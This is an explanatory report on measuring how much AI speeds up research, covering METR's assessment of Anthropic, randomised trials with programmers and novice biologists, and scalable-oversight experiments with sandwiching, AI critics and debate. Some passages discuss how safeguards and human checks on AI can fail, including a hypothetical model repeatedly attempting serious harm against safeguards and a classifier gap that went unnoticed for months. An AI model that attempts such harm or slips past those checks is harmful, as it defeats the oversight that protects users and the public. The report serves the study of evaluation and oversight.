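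By October 2026, the average speedup that Anthropic employees reported in their own work from using the company's most capable internal model had reached about 12x, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Employees voted in informal Slack polls by adding emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

Counting code has these problems too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A reader of Kwa's post suggested a way to see why. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every result needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could produce at most twice as many results, using twice as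 much code. An eightfold increase therefore means that people are writing far more code per result, or that the kind of work has changed. Some of the extra code may run useful experiments, but counting lines does not show how much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company can measure its overall progress without asking staff how productive they feel. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews, reviewed data on headcount and AI usage, and took no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which also includes measurements from model training, computing power by area, benchmark scores for internal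 models, analyses of AI speed-ups and forecasts for a future model. METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

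Mowshowitz explains that with only the public models, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Adding models that Anthropic used internally but had not released made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

The confidence interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or, as Brinsa notes, the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make its later pace look more impressive.

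METR settled on about 2x after considering other evidence, though its team did not fully agree, and said that 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it. The figure is a careful judgment by people with unusual access, but it measures progress on tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how well it applies to broader work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can also progress faster by hiring people or buying more computing power, so doubling the pace of progress does not necessarily mean an AI uplift of 2x. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI.

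The 80% is METR's subjective estimate. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR could see how many people Anthropic employed, but the public cannot check how METR weighed hiring against AI.

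Computing power is also needed for experiments, as well as for training the models that a company eventually uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more of it, since otherwise their ideas wait in a queue. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

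and concludes that after allowing for this extra compute, AI's share is below 50%. To see how this works, suppose that AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its research compute to match. Progress doubles. With the added labour alone, it would have risen by only 46%.

If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the whole doubling, since without AI there would have been neither the speedup nor the extra compute. If Anthropic would have bought the compute anyway, AI caused less than half of the doubling. Tadepalli's calculation estimates only what AI contributes when compute is held fixed, which is more useful to a safety team that cannot expect more compute when it gets a better assistant.

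Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, starts from the same doubling and works backwards. Progress depends on better methods as well as on training compute, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and research compute matter equally for finding better methods, then with compute fixed:

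required labour uplift = (acceleration in methods)²

This gives 4x to 9x. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that the current uplift to labour may be about 10x. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12x from the Slack polls.

The match shows that a poll result of 12x and a company-wide acceleration of 2x can both be true, because they measure different things, but it is only weak evidence that the poll is accurate. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it is sensitive to Tadepalli's point about compute. If research compute had also doubled relative to its earlier trend, the labour uplift needed under the same formula would be only 2x to 4.5x, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

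### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The omissions listed in Bot Mutiny include measurements from intermediate stages, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions had affected its findings. It cautioned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

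Anyone outside the two organisations therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than METR thinks is ideal. METR disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that unpublished evidence can matter, because its private version was less definite than its public one about how much AI speeds up research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the public version described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than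 too low, but it also called a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated a 1.97x acceleration from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

A difference of 0.03 would normally be meaningless given this much uncertainty, but it matters here because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. Readers could therefore take "not yet by a factor of 2" as reassurance. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

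### Is any of this about safety research?

None of these figures covers safety research alone. The Epoch index measures what models can do, so the finding of about 2x concerns how fast Anthropic makes them more capable. The staff polls and code counts cover technical employees in general. METR's survey and transcript study include people who evaluate AI for risks, but they measure the time and value of that work, not whether it made any model safer.

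METR had planned to look at how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. The compute figure is therefore missing, though it would have measured only an input to safety research.

Much of safety research involves writing code and running experiments, and the gains there may be similar to the general figures. Other parts depend on judgment about evidence that has no clear score. METR's finding about capabilities applies least well to those parts because it comes from well-specified tasks.

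A developer that wants to know whether its safety work is keeping up with capabilities also needs to measure the rate of progress in both over the same period, preferably with the same method. If AI doubles the pace of capabilities work and multiplies the value of safety work by 1.4, the lowest median in METR's survey, then a safety team completes 30% less useful work for each step in capability than before (1.4/2 = 0.7). If AI doubles the value of safety work too, the team completes as much per step as before. A survey of the safety team would show a large gain in both cases.

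### Flaws found and flaws fixed

What happens to AI's output is easier to track in computer security, because a team can count both the flaws the AI finds and the flaws that get fixed. Suppose a developer's AI models report 5,000 software flaws to maintainers, the people responsible for the software, and a public ledger shows fixes for 200 of them.

Only 4% of these imagined flaws have a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Maintainers have also had little time to fix recently reported flaws. Even so, counting discoveries would give a very different impression of the project from counting fixes.

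A gap like this opens when AI speeds up finding flaws more than repairing them. Suppose the maintainers of one program can fix 50 flaws a month, and AI raises the number of reports from 50 to 500 without changing how many they can fix. Users are safer only if the extra reports let the maintainers fix more dangerous flaws first, and users may be less safe if sorting through the reports takes time away from repairs. An AI that wrote reliable fixes could help users more than one that found another thousand flaws.

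Even the number of fixes is only a proxy for reduced risk, because attackers never use most software flaws, and repairing one prevents harm only if somebody would have exploited it. But it is a much better proxy than the number of reports. A safety team could keep a similar record for its own findings, noting when the developer changed a model or delayed a release because of an audit.

### Why a quiet record proves little

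A developer still needs these intermediate measures even if its models have been in use for a year and have caused no catastrophe. That record is good news, but it has at least three possible explanations. The safeguards may work, the models may not be capable of serious harm, or nobody may have noticed what went wrong.

METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence Anthropic presented. The conclusion was probably right, but limited capability will stop being a reason for it as models improve.

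When models are weak, a year without serious harm is little evidence that safeguards work. For example, suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful ten times a year. Working safeguards stop 90% of the attempts, and useless ones stop none. An attempt that gets past the safeguards succeeds 1% of the time if the model is weak and 50% if it is strong.

| Chance of a year without serious harm | Weak model | Strong model |
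|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work | 99% | 60% |
| Safeguards are useless | 90% | 0.1% |

Someone who was undecided about whether the safeguards worked would be only 52% confident in them after a year of using a weak model without a serious incident. With a strong model, they would be more than 99% confident. But if the strong model's safeguards were useless, that person would almost certainly find out through a serious incident.

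These figures also depend on somebody noticing the harm, and developers do not always notice when a safeguard fails. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's risk report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap, and finding it led the company to conclude that the risk was higher than it had thought.

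## Randomised trials of people working with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who works with AI, or which tasks people may use it for. They can then compare the results, whereas surveys and usage logs leave them to guess how the same work would have gone without AI.

When people choose which jobs to do with AI, the results can show a gain that AI didn't cause. Suppose a programmer uses AI for all the one-hour jobs and does the three-hour jobs by hand, and AI makes no difference to either. The jobs done with AI will still take a third as long as the others. If a coin toss decides which jobs are done with AI, each group gets a similar mix of short and long jobs, and the false gain disappears. Randomisation also tends to balance factors that researchers can't adjust for afterwards because nobody recorded them, such as how tired the programmer was.

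Randomisation makes the two groups in a trial comparable with each other, but it does not make the participants typical, and it cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. METR encountered both limits in a series of trials that began in early 2025.

### Slower with AI, and sure of the opposite

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers regularly contributed to open-source projects, whose code is public, and had worked on their project for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

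Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their own working time, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

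Fixing the tasks before the coin toss was an improvement on earlier field experiments, which had found gains of 14% to 51% by counting things like lines of code or submitted changes. As with Anthropic's code counts, such figures can rise without people getting more done. Becker and colleagues instead measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative result means that AI saved time. Over 246 tasks the result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts did no better, since economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning specialists a 38% cut.

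The raw averages showed an even larger slowdown, of 34%. With only 246 tasks, random assignment can leave the groups somewhat uneven, and the programmers' own forecasts suggested that the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. The researchers therefore adjusted for difficulty. This worked because the programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, and their main error was in predicting how AI would affect their speed.

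Screen recordings showed that the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The trial was too small to test these explanations separately.

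Several of these explanations would not apply to someone working on unfamiliar code or with a better model, so the trial cannot show how AI affected programmers in general, even in 2025. Its interval accounts for chance variation within the trial but not for differences between groups of programmers. A forum reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that AI's effect varies between settings as much as effects vary in medical and economic trials. If so, repeat trials could find anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase, and the probability that AI slows people down on average is only 66% to 79%. That assumption may not suit programming, but the reanalysis is right that a single small trial is weak evidence of AI's effect elsewhere.

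### Permission to use AI versus using it

The 19% figure measures the effect of being allowed to use AI. The programmers could choose not to use AI when they thought it would not help, and the recordings show they did so in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed. In 3 of 54 recordings, a programmer used AI when the rules forbade it.

Researchers usually handle this by intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, whatever people did afterwards. A task assigned to the AI group counts as "with AI" even if nobody used any. Removing such tasks would exclude the ones where programmers expected AI to be useless. Similar tasks would remain in the other group, where nobody had to decide whether to use AI, so the groups would no longer be comparable.

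A rough estimate of the effect of actually using AI is still possible:

effect of use ≈ effect of permission / (share using AI when allowed − share using it when forbidden)

With the trial's figures, this gives a slowdown of about 24%, from 19% / (0.836 − 0.056). The calculation assumes that permission to use AI makes no difference to people who don't use it, and that the recorded tasks were typical. For a manager deciding whether to buy a tool for a team, the effect of permission is usually more relevant, because the team will sometimes ignore the tool too.

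Intention-to-treat analysis still needs a result for every task in the trial. If nobody does a task, no analysis can determine how long it would have taken.

### The people and tasks that went missing

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with nearly the same design as the first. The new trial was much larger, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks, and METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the second trial's results.

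| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Only ten of the original 16 programmers came back, and both of the later intervals include zero effect, so the large apparent reversal in the returning programmers' figure is uncertain. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped programmers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

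The main problem was that programmers had become less willing to work without AI. More of them than before refused to take part if it meant doing half their work by hand. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks the lower pay contributed, but that the main cause was programmers' higher expectations of AI.

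A made-up example shows how much withholding can matter. Suppose programmers have 100 tasks, each of which takes ten hours by hand. With AI, 70 of them take nine hours and the other 30 take three hours and 20 minutes.

| Tasks in the trial | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1,000 | 730 | 27% |
| 85 (half of the 30 withheld) | 850 | 680 | 20% |
| 70 (all of the 30 withheld) | 700 | 630 | 10% |

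If the programmers withhold all 30 of the tasks that AI helps with most, the trial measures a saving of 10%, when the true saving across all 100 tasks is 27%. The randomisation still works, so 10% is correct for the 70 tasks included. Adding more programmers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 27%.

Refusing to take part has a similar effect if the people who refuse are those who gain most. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound, though it notes that withholding and refusal seem to affect only a minority of programmers and tasks. Even substantial withholding would not raise these results to the gains people report in surveys. Suppose the new programmers withheld 30% of their work, measured in hours by hand, and AI would have cut the time for that part to a third. Their overall saving would rise from 4% to about 23%,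 or working 1.3 times as fast. The median answer in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers was 3x, although that survey covered different people and later tools.

Other problems arose after randomisation. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks, the measured average time without AI is too short, and the trial again understates AI's help. Some said they wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work was not always comparable. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Nobody knows whether these last two problems raise or lower the estimate. Programmers also chose different kinds of task because they had agents, so even an accurate measure of time saved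 would not have measured value uplift.

### One task for everyone

METR considered several ways to fix the design. Paying participants more and running shorter, more intensive trials might persuade people to accept random assignment. Randomising people instead of tasks would give them no reason to withhold particular tasks, but people who might have to do all their work without AI would have even more reason to refuse to take part. It would also make the estimate less precise, because in the original design each programmer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill largely cancelled out. A simpler option was to choose the task for everyone.

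METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that took this approach in November. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further, run as fast as possible. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8x.

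Participants in this pilot could not withhold tasks, and none had to work without AI. Without a no-AI condition, the pilot gives no direct estimate of how much either model helps compared with working by hand. Fable 5 makes people 1.8 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI if Opus 4.6 does not help at all, and 2.7 times as fast if Opus 4.6 makes them 1.5 times as fast. The pilot is more useful to a team that already works with AI and is deciding whether to change models.

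Measuring the time needed to match a result can also make a small improvement look large, because most people find the easy savings early and then progress slows. For example, people using the older model might get a script's running time down to 42 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and to 40 minutes after eight, while people using the newer model reach 40 minutes after 4.4 hours. The speed-up is 1.8x, but after 4.4 hours the newer model's advantage is only two minutes of running time. Whether those two minutes matter depends on how often the team runs the script.

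Active human time also differs from elapsed time, because an agent can keep working while the person does something else. Saving almost half of the person's hours therefore does not necessarily halve the number of days the project takes.

The pilot and the earlier trials don't by themselves show a trend from slowdown to speed-up, because the 2025 trials compared AI with no AI on tasks that programmers chose from their own projects, while the pilot compared two AI models on a single research task. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts. The pilot's task was also unusually easy to score, since anyone can time a script, and doing well at it is different from deciding which experiment is worth running.

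### A laboratory trial that contradicted the benchmarks

The largest gap between benchmark and trial results is in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Many people worried that such a model could help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly at Active Site, a research organisation, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

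The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. Half were then randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, and the other half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions. The main outcome was completing a workflow of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

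Four of the 77 people with AI completed the workflow (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect. The interval for the effect runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group did show signs of progress. More of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided four of the trial's tasks, including the three in the workflow, into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. By pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had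 finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Gains on single steps can be hard to see in the final result. Suppose a workflow has five independent steps, and AI raises the chance of passing each one from 60% to 65%. The chance of finishing then rises by almost half, from 7.8% to 11.6%, but a trial would need more than 900 people in each group to detect the increase by the usual statistical standards. A safety team could therefore miss a real improvement if it measures only finished audits, or overrate one that hardly affects what gets finished if it measures only steps.

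The cell results also show why intention-to-treat analysis matters. With all 153 participants included, the p-value was 0.059, just missing the usual 5% threshold. If AI had no effect, a difference this large in its favour would arise about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025. But people decided for themselves whether to keep attending, and if AI affected who gave up, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. Hong and colleagues sensibly treat the analysis of all 153 as the main one.

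### What the forecasters got wrong

Before the results came out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) estimated that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the workflow. They overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming even higher rates, 40% and 19%. Because the true rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

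Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Unlike METR's programmers, the AI group became less enthusiastic with experience, perhaps because dead cells are an obvious sign of failure.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate the help beginners get because experts write the questions, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a bad answer. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the other group but got them right no more often. An inexperienced auditor could have the same difficulty with an assistant that scores well on questions about auditing.

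One of the trial's organisers put its cost at $1.9 million in a post for METR. That is more than the estimated $0.4 million for the virology benchmark on which o3 beat the experts, but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Staffing the trial was a bigger obstacle than money, since the work occupied a team of four for more than a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model in the same trial would be fairly cheap.

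The organiser also argues that trials like this one may underestimate what AI can do in the real world. A trial measures the model's ability together with the participants' skill at using it, which may take months to develop. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify the problem. Other companies may also build tools that make the same model more useful.

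The trial gives this argument limited support. People who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. But the trial did not randomise how much people used AI, and those who were struggling may have asked for the most help, which would hide a benefit. The organiser concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

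Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate AI's help depends on the purpose of the trial. Someone assessing whether AI could help a terrorist should worry most about underestimating it. A company relying on AI to speed up its safety work should worry most about overestimating it, because the company may take too much risk if AI helps less than estimated. It should pay particular attention to anything that makes a trial easier than ordinary work, such as clearly defined tasks or training that busy staff would skip.

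### Moving models and leaky control groups

The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had run into many of the same difficulties. They described nine kinds of problem, and the researchers considered only one specific to language models, namely that the system being tested may change during the study. This happened in Active Site's trial, where participants got access to GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. Its result is therefore an average over a changing set of models.

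*Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it goes out of date sooner. The Active Site trial's results appeared six months after its last session. The trial's organiser proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check whether cheaper benchmarks are still informative. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after releasing a model.

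The control group can change as well. "Without AI" meant different things in the two 2025 projects. METR let programmers keep using search engines, some of which use AI, while Active Site blocked even the AI summaries that search engines display. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, a group without any AI becomes harder to create and less representative of how people really work. People who have used agents every day for a year may also have become slower at working without them, which would make AI look more helpful than it would have for the same people a year earlier.

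People in the control group may also use AI secretly, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 40% to 60%. If a quarter of the control group uses it anyway, that group's success rate rises to 45%, and the measured gain is 15 points instead of 20. At Active Site, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Contamination is harder to prevent among colleagues, because someone without the tool can still benefit from a teammate's AI-written code. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore suggests randomising whole groups where people are likely to share work.

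Participants also know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try. Drug trials can hide who gets the treatment by giving the control group a placebo, but there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot.

### Stricter standards of evidence

*Principles and Guidelines* sets out 33 guidelines for such trials. One is to require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before treating a new claim about AI's effects as established, because early false positives could mislead a young field. Neither analysis of Active Site's cell results would meet this threshold, nor would the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial, whose confidence interval starts at 2%. With the stricter threshold, a trial needs about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. For a safety team choosing between two assistants, the looser threshold may be good enough, as long as the team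 reports the uncertainty and can easily reverse its choice.

Another aim is to let outsiders check the work. The paper cites evidence that only 34% of reanalyses of the same data in the social and behavioural sciences closely match the original estimate, and that effects in repeat studies are typically less than half as large as in the originals. Nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow all of the paper's 33 guidelines are more reliable.

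Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were unlikely ever to be published because of commercial or security concerns, so outsiders will probably never be able to check them. The median study had only 110 participants. Just one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews reveal little about the trials that companies run internally.

### No trial of safety research itself

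None of these trials had participants do AI safety research. The practitioners' studies covered fields including biology, software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences, but Paskov and colleagues do not list safety research among them. The Active Site trial is relevant to safety because it measured how much AI might help with misuse, but it did not measure how much AI helps people prevent harm.

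METR's November pilot is the most relevant evidence, because safety researchers also fine-tune models and wait for scripts to finish. The pilot offers little guidance on the parts of their work that depend on judgment.

A trial of safety research could borrow the pilot's design and compare a new model with an old one, since safety researchers who use AI all day may be as unwilling to give it up as METR's programmers were. But if each person does the task only once, differences in skill no longer cancel out, and the trial needs many more people. Suppose one researcher in six takes at least 1.8 times as long as the median researcher. By the usual standards, a trial would need about 35 people in each group to detect a 1.5x speed-up, and about 170 to detect a 1.2x speed-up. Few safety teams have that many people, so several organisations would probably have to run the trial together, or one would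 have to randomise its teams over time.

Measuring how long the researchers took would be easier than judging whether they also did better work, which would require a known correct answer. The organisers could create one by planting a flaw in a model, but most open research questions don't have one.

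## Experiments on AI-assisted checking

Checking is the easiest kind of safety work to score because researchers can pick questions whose answers they already know. With and without AI help, they can then count how many errors people catch and how many false alarms people raise by rejecting something that was fine.

### Between the novice and the expert

Many of these experiments follow a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The AI must be more capable than the non-experts in the experiment but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the AI without the experts' help, and the experts grade the results at the end. The non-experts therefore rely on a system that knows more than they do and that they can't fully trust, as everyone may have to do with more capable AI.

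Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version with an Anthropic model, using answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with the model about difficult exam questions, or about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to read.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
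| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The pairs beat both people alone and the AI alone by a wide margin, but each column is based on only four people. The researchers had removed a fifth person from each group who, without help, scored far above the others and above the AI. This was reasonable because sandwiching requires people who know less than the AI, but the people removed were also those the AI was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the model.

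AI help also raised participants' confidence, from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the story questions. On the exams, this turned slight underconfidence into slight overconfidence. On the stories, it brought confidence close to participants' actual accuracy. When the participants' combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories.

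In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data and found that people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the AI. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. The pattern also fits a strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the AI's answers to the rest.

With that strategy, the pair can outscore both the person and the AI without anyone judging an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the others, scoring about 48. The AI gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person accepts the AI's answers to the 70 questions they don't know, they score 72 (30 + 42). Once a newer AI also knows the 30 answers the person knows, the pair scores no higher than the AI alone.

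### Critics that catch more and invent more

Another approach is to have an AI point out possible flaws and let a person decide which are real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of short texts. For part of the test, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the AI's criticisms.

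The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. The valid share hardly changed, at 73% without AI help and 71% with it, but assisted reviewers made many more criticisms, so false alarms also increased. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, or about 55%, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, or roughly 70%. The experiment had no condition with the AI working alone, so it could not show whether the reviewers added anything.

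OpenAI's next attempt, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), did make that comparison. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code. Contractors put subtle bugs into AI-written programs and recorded them, so the researchers knew which bugs a reviewer should find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each review and caught far fewer of these bugs than CriticGPT did.

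On a separate set of naturally occurring bugs, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that the assisted reviewers outperformed unassisted reviewers 60% of the time. However, the assisted reviewers were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They reported more imaginary or trivial bugs than unassisted reviewers did, but fewer than CriticGPT did.

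The humans helped mainly by removing false alarms. This is useful because letting an AI critic list more suspicions is an easy way to catch more bugs, but it also produces more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues varied how many suspicions CriticGPT listed and found that, for a given rate of false alarms, human-AI teams were more thorough than the AI alone. They did not know which balance of catches and false alarms would be best for training a model. Reporting only the catches would hide which balance was chosen.

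### Two AIs arguing in front of a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

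Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters as stand-ins for future AI in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. They argued about a story that the judge could not read, but they could reveal short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which they heard from only one adviser. When GPT-4 played the debaters and advisers, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

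AI debaters soon did better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that human judges in that experiment were 88% accurate after a debate and 60% accurate without one. Some of the 28-point difference must come from reading quotations from a story the judges had never seen. Both experiments tested whether judges could extract what the debaters knew, but neither shows whether a judge and debaters together are more accurate than an AI that has read the story and answers directly.

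Newer experiments use questions on which judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points. AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the human judges, reaching 78.5% after the same kind of debate.

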